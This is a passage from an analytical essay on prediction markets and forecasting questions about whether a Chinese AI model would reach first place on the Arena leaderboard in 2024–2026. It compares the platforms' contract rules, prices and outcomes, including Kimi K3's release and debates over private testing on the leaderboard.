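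Running newer models on the current version of the test can't settle the underlying question, because their scores aren't comparable with o3's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original set.

### The March 2025 questions on Metaculus

Two months after R1's release, Metaculus asked whether a Chinese lab would overtake specific US companies on Arena. *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all OpenAI* (2025) opened and closed on 12 March and covered scores at the end of that month. The 32 forecasters gave this a 26.1% probability, with a range of 20% to 30%, and the question resolved No. *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all xAI* made the same comparison with xAI's models, and it also had 32 forecasters and resolved No.

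Such a short window helps because everybody forecasts with much the same information. But it also means that the 26.1% dates from 19 days before the outcome, with no later forecasts to show whether people changed their minds.

It isn't clear how many of the forecasters were people. Metaculus allowed bots on the OpenAI question and gave it half the normal weight in scoring. The question probably belonged to a tournament described by Wilson and Bash of Metaculus, in which 34 bot makers competed for $30,000 on 424 questions in the first quarter of 2025. If so, the 26.1% may mostly reflect forecasts made by language models.

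By February 2025, a Chinese lab needed only a small gain to take the lead on Arena. The top US model's lead over the top Chinese model had fallen from 103 points in January 2024 to 23, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index charted in Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. A 103-point lead means winning about 64 of every 100 decided votes, and a 23-point lead means winning about 53.

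But the US labs kept releasing models. By 14 April, OpenAI's best model on Arena was a version of ChatGPT-4o dated 26 March, two weeks after the forecasts closed. A background note in Good Judgment Open's *Among the best highest ranked large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2025) lists Google first among organisations that day, OpenAI second and xAI third. A Chinese lab would have needed to pass OpenAI's best model on the leaderboard on 31 March, even if that model came out after the forecasts closed.

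### Underrated labs or an unlikely event?

A forecaster who said Yes to the RAND question in October 2024 would probably have been right even if R1 had just missed the top three in January 2025. Another DeepSeek model shared third place in Cherry AI's June 2025 copy of the leaderboard, though with only the fifth-highest score, and that was still within 12 months of the question's opening.

A lucky week on the leaderboard is therefore a poor explanation. Luck could still have played another role, since the same company was responsible both times and its later success presumably built on the earlier one. Without DeepSeek, the question might well have resolved No. Forecasters in 2024 had to judge the chance that at least one Chinese lab would break through, and they may have paid too much attention to the better-known labs.

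Other forecasts from the time also gave Chinese labs a modest chance. Manifold's *Will China be competitive in the LLM race* was on whether a Chinese model would tie or beat a leading US lab's best by the end of 2024. It stood at 29% on 20 September 2024, with 455 traders. On 3 January 2025, Polymarket traders gave a 2% chance that any company grouped under "Other" would have the top model at the end of that month. That group included every Chinese lab (Mousterou, 2025). The traders were right to be sceptical, because R1 came third.

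Question writers may have underrated Chinese labs more than forecasters did. In December 2024, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* named five US companies and covered Chinese labs only under "Another organization". The 2025 edition had a separate option for a Chinese organisation, which forecasters gave a 10% chance in January 2026.

The compute questions from 2023 and 2024 had also resolved sooner than forecasters expected. Together with R1, this suggests forecasters were somewhat too cautious about Chinese labs before 2025. The Arena gap was closing so fast that a forecast nearer 50% on the top-three question would have been easy to defend. But nobody had the 23-point figure in October, because it came after R1's release.

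The main evidence that forecasters then overcorrected is the March question. A 30% chance spread evenly over a year comes to about 2% for any 19 days, but Metaculus forecasters gave 26% to a harder outcome in that time. Some increase was justified, because R1 had already brought a Chinese lab close to the top and a single new release might have been enough. But 26% still seems high, because that release would have had to come out, collect its votes and beat OpenAI's latest model in under three weeks.

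Manifold's FrontierMath market offers some support. A trader was bidding 46% for Yes just before R1's release, and orders at 55% and 60% appeared in the later discussion. By July the price was 23%. But these were a few orders in play money, and the price could have fallen because traders no longer expected Epoch AI to run the test.

Traders in the other o3 market gave a 20% chance on 8 January, before R1 came out. RAND's forecasters had recently given only a slightly higher chance to a much easier achievement, with a year to do it. Part of the apparent shift in opinion after R1 may therefore reflect that Manifold's traders were more optimistic about Chinese labs than RAND's forecasters from the start.

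By the end of 2025 the excitement had faded. *DeepSeek v3.2 is okay and cheap but slow*, a review of the company's new model, described it as good value and strong in mathematics, but not at the frontier and worse in practice than its benchmark scores implied.

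## 2025: the first real-money markets on a Chinese model ranking first

In 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi both offered contracts on whether a Chinese model would reach first place on Arena that year. On Polymarket, 893 traders exchanged about $338,000, according to Struct, a site that tracks the platform's trades. Robinhood also sold Kalshi's contract, and its page *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* listed it at 3 cents on 17 December 2025. Another copy of the page from around the same time listed it at 2 cents. No Chinese model had reached number one by mid-2026, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, so both contracts must have resolved No.

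By the end, Polymarket's traders expected the market to resolve No. Of the last 25 trades, 23 were purchases of Yes at 0.1 cents, which together cost about $2. One trader spent $2,060 on No at 99.9 cents and made a profit of about $2. An earlier Polymarket contract with the same tie rule covered the period to 31 March 2025 and drew less interest, with 271 people trading $78,000, according to Struct's *Will a Chinese model become #1 before April?*

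On 9 February 2024, Kalshi certified a contract on whether a Chinese company would have the top-ranked model, according to the US derivatives regulator's register, the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024). The next day it opened an easier market, on whether a Chinese model would reach the top ten that year. Kalshi's *Chinese LLM ranked in the top ten in 2024?* (2024) records that trading closed after six days, when Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had qualified, with only $2,194 traded.

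In May 2024 Kalshi filed terms for a market on whether a Chinese model would rank above the best model from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Its explanation implies that beating any one of the three would have been enough. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) counts an organisation as Chinese if it was founded in the People's Republic or has its headquarters there. Polymarket's 2025 rules covered any model "owned by a Chinese company" but did not define that phrase.

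### Highest score or sole first place

Polymarket's contract required a Chinese model to have the highest Arena score, alone or tied, at some point before the end of the year. Kalshi's required a Chinese model to be first under Rank (UB), with style control removed, and allowed ties only between Chinese models.

An invented leaderboard shows how the two could have come apart:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank (UB) |
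|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 1470 | 1462 to 1478 | 1 |
| US model A | 1466 | 1460 to 1472 | 1 |
| US model B | 1450 | 1445 to 1455 | 3 |

The Chinese model has the highest score, so a Yes on Polymarket pays $1. But the model's lower limit of 1462 is below model A's upper limit of 1472, so the two share first rank and a Yes on Kalshi pays nothing.

With intervals of this width, the Chinese model would need a lead of more than 14 points for Kalshi's contract to pay. That is a small margin in quality, since a model with a 15-point lead wins only about 52 of every 100 decided votes. But Kalshi's rule required statistical confidence that the Chinese model was ahead, which depends on the number of votes. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many votes.

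This made the Kalshi contract particularly hard to win with a new release. A lab is most likely to take the lead just after launching a model, when the model has few votes and a wide confidence interval. The model might share first place for weeks while votes came in, and a US lab could release a better one in the meantime.

If both platforms used the same table, any result that resolved Kalshi's market to Yes would also have resolved Polymarket's to Yes, because a model can't be alone at first rank without having the highest score. A Yes contract should therefore never have cost more on Kalshi than on Polymarket. But in December it cost 2 to 3 cents on Kalshi, against 0.1 cents in Polymarket's last trades. I wouldn't read much into the difference, because the prices are from different days and Kalshi's contracts trade in whole cents, with a minimum of 1 cent.

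After Arena dropped the Rank (UB) column in November, it was unclear which ranking Kalshi would use. Under the new ranking by score, the Chinese model in the example would be alone in first place and Kalshi's contract would pay. Robinhood's page still named Rank (UB) a month later, but traders couldn't know whether Kalshi would calculate the old rank itself. Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* shows that the 2026 contract still requires the model to be alone in first place and refers only to "Rank".

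DeepSeek-R1's tie for first place with style control on had already shown how much these details could matter. A contract that accepted a shared rank and used that table would have resolved Yes within days of R1's release. Kalshi's rules excluded the result both because R1 shared first place and because they used a different table. Polymarket's rules accepted ties only between equal scores.

### Chinese companies in the "best model" markets

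Far more money went into Polymarket's markets on which company would have the best model on a given date. The one for the end of August 2025 drew $7.5 million and 3,467 comments, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. By August, DeepSeek and Alibaba had their own outcomes instead of being grouped under "Other", with volumes of $852,000 and $458,000 in Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*. Together they drew almost four times as much as the year-long contract on any Chinese model ranking first.

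The market for 31 December 2025 also had an outcome for Tencent. Google won, and the outcomes for all three Chinese companies resolved No. Tencent's outcome drew $4.1 million, according to Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?*, nearly as much as Google's $4.2 million.

This doesn't show that traders saw Tencent as a contender. Yes on Tencent stood at 0.05 cents a day before the market settled, and Microsoft, which also lost, had the highest listed volume of any outcome, at $8.7 million. Much of the money probably came from people buying No at just under a dollar for a tiny, almost certain profit, like the trader who spent $2,060 to make $2. The volumes are also inexact. Accrue gives $1.3 million for Google's outcome in the August market, while Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31?* gives $2 million, from 3,554 traders.

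Manifold and Good Judgment Open ran similar questions without real-money contracts:

| Date | Question | Google | OpenAI | Options covering Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold, best at end of 2025 | 52% | 19% | Alibaba's Qwen 1.6%, "Other" 4% |
| September 2025, final forecast | Good Judgment Open, first on 30 September | 84% | 10% | "Another organization" 1% |
| November 2025, final forecast | Good Judgment Open, first on 14 November | 93% | 3% | "Another organization" 0% |
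| December 2025 | Manifold, best at end of 2025 | 82% | 12% | Qwen 1%, "Other" 1% |

Manifold had no separate option for DeepSeek, so the probability its traders gave Chinese labs as a group lies between the price of Qwen and the combined price of Qwen and "Other". That range was 1.6% to 5.6% in July and 1% to 2% by December. One trader wrote that Alibaba's Qwen releases gave them "some goosebumps", but such enthusiasm barely moved the price.

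Each of these markets would have treated the invented leaderboard differently from Kalshi's Chinese contract. Good Judgment Open broke ties between companies by score, so the Chinese company would have won outright. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* followed Kalshi's company market, except that two tied companies would each get half. In Polymarket's August market, the Chinese company would have won on score. If the scores had been equal, the win would have gone to the company first in alphabetical order, which would have put Alibaba ahead of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

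The Manifold page also records a clarification that softens Kalshi's tie rule. In March 2024, two versions of GPT-4 shared first place with Claude 3 Opus, and Kalshi explained that a tie between models from the same company would not stop that company from winning. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have lost that day, but OpenAI would have won if only its own two models had tied. The 2025 contract's exception for several Chinese models applies the same idea to a country.

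Good Judgment Open's November question also risked a dispute, because it relied on the Rank (UB) column as it stood on 14 November 2025, the day of Arena's change. Google won, and the crowd had given it a 93% chance, so forecasters had little reason to argue over which column to use.

### One check date or any day of the year

The company markets and the Chinese contracts also differed in when a lead counted. Polymarket settled its August company market on the scores at noon US Eastern time on 31 August, but its Chinese contract would have resolved Yes if a Chinese model had led at any time in the year.

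A lab that leads on 31 December has necessarily led at some time in the year, so the year-long contract can't be less likely to pay if the other rules are the same. How much likelier it is depends on how long leads last. For a day picked at random:

P(leads on that day) = P(leads at some time in the year) × (average days in the lead, if it leads) / 365

If a Chinese lab has a 10% chance of taking first place during the year and would hold it for five weeks on average, its chance of leading on a random day is about 1%. A trader could therefore pay 10 cents for the year-long contract and still refuse to pay 2 cents for a single-day contract.

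Traders can try to guess who will release a model just before the end of December. One Manifold trader argued that Google and OpenAI were so close that the winner would be whichever company released a model nearest to 31 December. The trader favoured Google because it released models slightly more often and seemed to care more about the leaderboard. This is a sensible way to bet on a single date, but it has little to do with which company is better at building models.

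Prices in the two kinds of market also add up differently. Only one company can win a single-date market with a tie-break, so the prices of all its outcomes should total about 100%. Polymarket's market on which companies would lead at some point in the year could resolve Yes for several of them, so its prices could total more than 100%. A 5% price for a Chinese lab in one market is therefore not comparable with 5% in the other.

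A year-long contract should also lose value as the months pass without a Chinese lead. If the chance is spread evenly over the year, a contract worth 10 cents in January is worth about 2.6 cents at the start of October and 0.4 cents with two weeks left. Kalshi's price on 17 December was much higher, at 3 cents. Read as a probability, that price is equivalent, at the same rate, to a chance of about 55% over a full year that a Chinese model would be clearly ahead of every US one, as the contract required.

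A trader who expected a big Chinese release at Christmas might have had a reason to pay 3 cents. Otherwise the price was probably too high. Trading costs and the tendency of very cheap contracts to be overpriced are more likely explanations than optimism about Chinese labs.

### GPT-5 and the style-control rule

The clearest case of a market's rule determining its favourite involved two US companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the company's price in Polymarket's August market fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Google's price rose from about 25% to about 80%, though Google had released nothing comparable that day. In *GPT-5*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited OpenAI's fall as evidence of how badly the model had disappointed people.

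*Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* took the graph to mean that traders expected Google to announce Gemini 3 before the end of the month. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out a simpler reason. The market used Arena scores with style control off, and on that table Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 1471 points to 1462. The writer had at first thought that GPT-5 was ahead, and changed the article after the discussion.

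Google's odds could rise even though, as one commenter objected, its model hadn't suddenly improved. Before the release, traders were guessing at GPT-5's score, and most expected it to beat Gemini's. Once the score was public, OpenAI could win only if GPT-5 gained ground or the company released something better within three and a half weeks. Because either was still possible, Google stood at 80% instead of close to 100%. Google did win.

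The 9-point gap means that Gemini would win about 51 of every 100 decided votes against GPT-5. That difference, too small for an ordinary user to notice, had moved Google's price by about 55 points. Such swings are normal for a contract that pays out only on the leader, but they make its price a poor measure of how good a new model is.

GPT-5 seems to have led the table with style control on, which would explain why some people thought the market had made a mistake. If so, OpenAI would probably have stayed the favourite had the market used that setting. Marcus may still have been right that users were disappointed, but the market price is weak evidence of that.

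Polymarket later offered both versions. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* shows a market with "Style Control On" in its title, which at least made the setting harder to overlook. Another such market, for December, had 18 outcomes and drew $2.4 million but only 19 comments, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*.

The rules of Polymarket's contract on a Chinese model never specified a style-control setting, although the platform's market on which companies would lead in 2025 required the style-control box to be unchecked. If a Chinese model had led only one of the two tables, traders would have argued over which one counted. They also could not have known in advance which setting would favor a Chinese model, since style control had helped some of DeepSeek's models and hurt others.

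## 2026: rival contracts, Kimi K3 and the latest prices

No Chinese model led Arena in 2025, and in 2026 traders could bet on the same event under three sets of rules. Polymarket had one contract that closed on 30 June and has another that closes on 31 December. Kalshi's contract also runs to the end of the year. Under all three, one day in first place is enough for a Yes.

According to the copy in Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, Polymarket kept its 2025 wording for the June contract, so a tie for the highest score was enough. It wrote the December contract more carefully: the rules, as copied by Struct, require a Chinese model to score strictly higher than every other model on the overall text board with style control off. The older rules didn't specify the style control setting. The December rules also name 11 companies that count as Chinese, including Moonshot,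 DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Read literally, they exclude any company without its headquarters in China, so a lab that moved its headquarters to Singapore would no longer count.

Kalshi's conditions are much the same as in 2025, including the exception for ties between Chinese models. Solflare's copy of the rules still lists LMSYS as the source, although LMSYS no longer runs the leaderboard. The rules also bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. That could exclude many people at AI companies, since labs test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels.

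| | Polymarket, to 30 June | Polymarket, to 31 December | Kalshi, to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Highest Arena score | Highest Arena score | First place by rank |
| Tie with a US model | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Style control | Not specified | Off | Off |
| Volume | $283,000 (3 June) | $25,000 (mid-June) | – |
| Yes, late April | – | 14% | 16% |
| Yes, mid-May | 2% | 8% to 9% | – |
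| Yes, early June | 1.8% | – | 12% |
| Yes, mid-June | – | 6% to 7% | 10% |

The June volume and the 1.8% price come from ClearMarket's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, which tracks both platforms. Accrue's copy, also from early June, gives a slightly lower volume of $250,000. On either figure, the June contract had at least ten times the volume of the December one, which 195 people had traded by mid-June.

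In late April, Kalshi's price was two points higher than Polymarket's December price, and in mid-June it was three or four points higher. It should not have been higher at all because, as in 2025, almost any result that pays on Kalshi also pays on Polymarket. The exception is a tie between two Chinese models, which Polymarket's wording seems to rule out. The gap probably existed because different people trade on the two platforms, and so little money was involved that few of them bothered to close it.

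Both year-end contracts became cheaper in the spring, and the passing of time explains only a little of the fall. If the chance of a Chinese lead had been the same every day, 14% in late April would have become about 13% by 18 May, not 8% or 9%. The new Chinese models' results are a more likely cause. Arena added Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to the text board on 22 April and DeepSeek's V4 Pro the next day, and traders may have lowered their estimates once it was clear that neither would lead.

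The April prices were high in any case, given the gap between US and Chinese labs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic an Arena score of 1,503 in March and Alibaba, the highest-scoring Chinese company on its list, 1,449. That 54-point gap was more than twice the gap Stanford had reported for February 2025. A Chinese lab had to close it by December while the US labs kept releasing models.

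### What the May prices implied for the second half of the year

With two Polymarket contracts on nearly the same event, the prices also show what traders expected between July and December. On 18 May, Orrery's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* listed the June contract at 2 cents, and Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* listed the longer one at 8 cents. The chance of a first Chinese lead in the second half of the year, if there had been none by June, is then:

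(P(by December) − P(by June)) / (1 − P(by June)) = (0.08 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 6%

Using the 9% in Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, another copy from mid-May, gives about 7%.

This figure is approximate because the two contracts had different tie rules. Part of the 2% was for a tie, which would have paid on the June contract but not on the December one, so that part should not be subtracted. If the whole 2% had been for ties, the answer would be 8%. The prices therefore implied a figure between 6% and 8%, ignoring rounding.

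Ties are more common than they might seem because Arena displays scores as whole points. Its top ten on 22 November 2026 included two pairs of models with equal scores. The June rules didn't specify whether models with the same displayed score would tie if their unrounded scores differed.

Both prices may also have been out of date, since according to Orrery nobody had traded either contract in the previous 24 hours. Rounding to whole cents alone could move the result by about a point either way.

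Even so, traders seem to have expected no breakthrough in the second half of the year. At the same daily rate, a 2% chance over the 43 days to the end of June becomes about 8% over the 184 days from July to December. The prices implied that much or slightly less. Evidently, traders either didn't expect Chinese labs to be much closer to first place by the autumn or expected the US labs to keep pace.

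### How the June contract ended

The June contract almost certainly resolved No. Arena (2026) ranked Moonshot's best model 31st, with 1,462 points, in a table dated 10 June. In early July, State of AI reported that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on the overall leaderboard. That wording does not rule out a brief lead, but even one day in first place would have been major news, and headlines about a Chinese breakthrough appeared only in mid-July, with Kimi K3.

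Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July, the day after the contract closed. The suspension did not help Chinese labs, because other US models were still well ahead of Moonshot's.

Polymarket let only approved people propose the outcome, according to ClearMarket. The result was clear, so there would have been little to dispute.

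### Kimi K3's first place

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 16 days after the June contract closed. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On the day of its release, K3 topped Arena's Frontend Code board, where people vote on web pages and interfaces built by two models. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* gives K3's score as 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,618. Moonshot's previous model had ranked 18th.

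The 48-point lead was solid, equivalent on Arena's scale to winning about 57 of every 100 decided votes. K3's score was based on very early votes, and Fable 5's was also fairly new because Arena had decided on 12 July to count only the votes cast since that model's return. But 0dev's weekly leaderboard summary, *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings*, still listed K3 first the following week.

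The contracts depend on the text board, which covers mathematics, creative writing and everyday questions as well as coding. K3 did well on that board but was not close to first place. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on release day that K3 had outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. Notebookcheck put it in the top ten. In the week of 20 July it was 11th with 1,485 points, and Claude models held the top six places.

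K3 scored 23 points higher than Moonshot's best model had on 10 June, and that gain moved the company from 31st place to 11th. Scores are so close together that a modest improvement can move a lab up 20 places, but the last ten places are harder to climb. 0dev's *Anthropic Dominates Arena LLM Leaderboard as Chinese Models Maintain Strong Positions* records that by mid-August K3 had slipped to 12th and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had passed it to rank 8th. Fable 5 was still first.

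### Headlines, share prices and contracts

K3's release produced some dramatic headlines, including Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article argues more narrowly that K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier a few weeks earlier, and that it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. It also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building stronger systems, and that Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training on the outputs of US models.

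Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said in a report carried by Fortune (2026) that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year" and that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed US ones. The second claim was true on the front-end board, but on Arena's own text board it held only for the US models that K3 had overtaken. Angelopoulos also told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese labs were only distilling American models.

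None of this could settle the contracts, because a bet on first place pays nothing for a model that is cheap, open and almost as good as the best. A trader who had predicted in May that a Chinese lab would beat every US model at front-end coding by August would have been right, but could have made money on the December contract only by selling it to a more optimistic buyer.

The wording mattered here too, although K3's release date happened to prevent a dispute. Polymarket's December rules name the overall text board, so K3's first place on another board clearly didn't count. The June rules mentioned only the "Chatbot Arena LLM Leaderboard". If Moonshot had released K3 three weeks earlier, holders of Yes could have argued that it had the highest score on an Arena leaderboard. They would probably have lost, because traders generally took the contract to mean the overall text ranking, but the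 price of Yes would have risen well above 2 cents during the dispute.

Shareholders reacted more strongly. On 17 July, Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, compared the week with the sell-off that followed DeepSeek-R1. A rival that is 11th on a leaderboard but costs 40% less can reduce what US companies earn from their models, so shares may fall for a reason unrelated to which lab is first. The stronger reaction therefore doesn't mean that either shareholders or contract traders had misjudged K3.

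Anthropic remained the clear favourite in the wider Polymarket betting on which company would lead. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*, published about a week after K3's release, described traders as overwhelmingly behind the company. A gambling site's description is a rough guide to prices, but the traders' view was sensible given the text board. K3 had still made a Chinese lead more likely than it had seemed in June, since Moonshot had shown that it could gain 23 points with one release. A small rise in the year-end contracts would have been justified, but not a large one.

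### The State of AI Report's prediction

In 2025 the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the US-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard" within a year. Its examples were LMArena and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In October 2026 the report graded this a hit because K3 had reached first place on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, also called WebDev. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) adds that this was a lead on one task and "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

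That grade is hard to reconcile with the standard the same publisher had set a few months earlier. In early July, its page on the prediction said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that a result had to cover broad capability and remain visible after routine leaderboard updates. First place in front-end coding meets the second condition at best.

K3 did not lead the prediction's other leaderboard either. It scored 57 points on the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index, which combines a range of tests, and placed third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 did come first on AutomationBench-AA, one of the company's individual tests, but that is another narrow win.

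The best defence of the grade is that the original sentence required only "a major leaderboard", and Arena's coding board is widely followed. The publisher adopted the stricter standard later, but it did so before it knew about K3, which makes that standard a better test than one chosen afterwards. The report graded the Chinese lab prediction a hit, one of only two that year. "Partial", the grade it gave to five of its ten predictions, would have fitted the evidence better.

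The publisher counted K3's result as a success, but it was worth nothing to anyone who had bought Yes on Polymarket or Kalshi because they agreed with the prediction. Although this doesn't mean the contracts were based on the better question, Polymarket holders at least knew beforehand which table would decide it.

### Which Chinese company is best?

Polymarket also ran markets that excluded US labs. Accrue's *Best Chinese AI Company end of June?* shows the rules of one of them. The winner was the Chinese company with the highest-ranked model on the text board at noon Eastern time on 30 June, with style control off. If models shared a rank, Polymarket would compare their scores, using unrounded values if necessary. One company had to win each of these markets, even if an American model ranked higher.

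They attracted very little money. According to Struct, only 27 people had traded the July contract on Alibaba by early June, for a total of $631. With so little trading, the price hardly counts as a forecast.

The question was a good one because the lead among Chinese labs kept changing. K3 was probably the best Chinese model when Polymarket checked the July market on the 31st. Arena added Qwen3.8 Max to the text board two days later, and Alibaba was ahead by mid-August. In Arena's autumn tables, Xiaomi was the top Chinese company without style control, and Moonshot was the top one with it. The style control setting may therefore also determine who wins such a market, though the two tables were some weeks apart.

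This turnover is one reason to prefer contracts that cover any Chinese lab. A trader may be able to reasonably estimate the chance that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Xiaomi will release the next strong model without knowing which of them it will be.

### A coding contract with an unlisted contender

On Kalshi, traders could also bet on which company would lead LiveBench's coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is a benchmark that scores models on fixed tasks, not on people's votes, and it changes its questions regularly so that models can't simply memorise the answers. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) listed these scores in late August:

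| Model | Company | Place | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1st | 85.99 |
| Smaug-Agentic | Abacus.AI | 5th | 82.47 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 9th | 81.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 16th | 78.89 |

Abacus.AI, a US company, made Smaug-Agentic by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K3. It scored a point higher than the original within about a month of the date on which Moonshot had promised to publish the weights. Kalshi had contracts on nine companies, not including Abacus.AI. If an unlisted company leads on 31 December, all nine contracts become worthless.

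A Chinese model could therefore provide most of the winner's capability without a payout for anyone who had bet on the company that developed it. The same would be true of Polymarket's Arena contract, which depends on whether a Chinese company owns the leading model. This could happen more often because Chinese labs publish the weights of so many of their best models. It also complicates the usual story about distillation, because an American company would be improving its position by building on Chinese work.

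An eight-member panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If that is right, a set of Yes contracts, one on each of the nine listed companies, would be worth 90.5 cents rather than the full dollar traders might assume. The panel's median forecasts were 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, while traders on Kalshi were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic contracts. The panel expected new releases to change the rankings before December and thought OpenAI might release a new model in its Codex line for programming. Traders seem to have given more weight to Anthropic's two-point lead.

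Nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. To win, a Chinese company would need a model that scored at least four and a half points higher than K3, and more if the US labs improved. The panel suggested that a new open model in the last quarter might raise the chance of an unlisted winner, which would be bad for everyone holding Yes.

### The standings at the end of the year

US labs soon raised the score to beat on Arena. In September, Fable 5 had 1,506 points on Arena's text board, about 20 more than K3 had scored in July. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) entered six models in August and September, but none took the lead. On 30 September, Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

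Polymarket's traders had backed Anthropic heavily in July and were right to doubt Moonshot, but by 13 October they favoured Google. They gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month and Anthropic 23%, according to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after introducing its Muse Wonder models, and OpenAI was below 1%. That left about 3% for everyone else, including xAI and every Chinese lab.

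On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first with 1,527 points. Google models were also listed second and third, though Meta's Muse Wonder tied with the third at 1,512. Anthropic had the other six places in the top ten. No Chinese model was in the top ten, but Arena recommended two for their price, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it described as near the frontier at a tenth of the cost.

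The contracts use Arena's table with style control off. In the autumn version, Xiaomi's model had 1,491 points, and its confidence interval of ±9 points put it fifth at best. It was 35 points behind the leading Google model, slightly closer than K3 was on the default table. Before the end of December, a Chinese lab would therefore need to improve by much more than the 23 points that Moonshot gained with K3.

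A new model would still have time to collect votes, since K3 was in the top ten within days of its release, but no Chinese model is good enough. The mid-June prices give a rough estimate of what the year-end contracts should be worth on 5 December, with 26 days left, if nothing else had changed. Spread evenly over the rest of the year, a 6% to 7% chance in mid-June shrinks to just under 1%, and Kalshi's 10% shrinks to about 1.4%. Even those figures look a little high given how far behind Chinese models were in November, unless a lab is about to release something much better than K3.

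## What first place on a leaderboard says about the gap between US and Chinese labs

In early December 2026, a contract on a Chinese model ranking first by the end of the year should have been worth about a cent. The price can be that low even when the gap between US and Chinese labs is small, because the contract pays only if a Chinese lab overtakes every US lab on one leaderboard. Most estimates put the lag between four and nine months, and according to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap had largely closed.

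### The case for settling bets on Arena

A bet needs a source that neither side controls. The training-compute questions of 2023 had no such source, but Arena meets that need well. Its leaderboard is public, changes often and draws on so many people's votes that no single tester decides who wins. Visitors type new prompts every day, so a lab can't memorise the questions as it could with a fixed test. They also choose their own topics, so the board covers more than a test of school mathematics or bug fixing. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its voting data, so outsiders can check at least part of the calculation.

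Visitors vote for whichever of two answers they prefer, which is not always the better one. Style control corrects for length and formatting, but not for a flattering tone or a confident mistake. Few visitors will check a long proof before they vote. A model that can finish a day's programming work may also gain little in the rankings from that ability if most prompts are short questions that its rivals answer just as well.

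### Private testing

The largest US labs may also have an advantage in how they use the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million battles. They counted 27 unreleased models that Meta tested on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google in early 2025. A lab that tests many versions and publishes only the best can pick the one that voters really do like most. It also benefits from luck, because every measured score contains some error:

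average of the highest of N measured scores > average of one measured score

This holds even if all N versions are identical. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

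Arena replied that the 17-point difference between the identical models was within the margin of error, and that any lab may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also rejected the paper's largest figure, a gain of about 100 points from private testing, because it came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions varied. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, a gain that disappears as new votes come in.

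Eleven points is roughly what luck alone would produce. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 random draws averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or 13 to 14 points. But collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage a lab gets from picking the version voters like most. Arena considers that advantage legitimate because it wants to help labs find their best models.

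Luck matters most when a model first appears on the leaderboard, and one day in first place is enough for the 2026 contracts to resolve Yes. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Labs may still test several versions and withdraw those that do badly.

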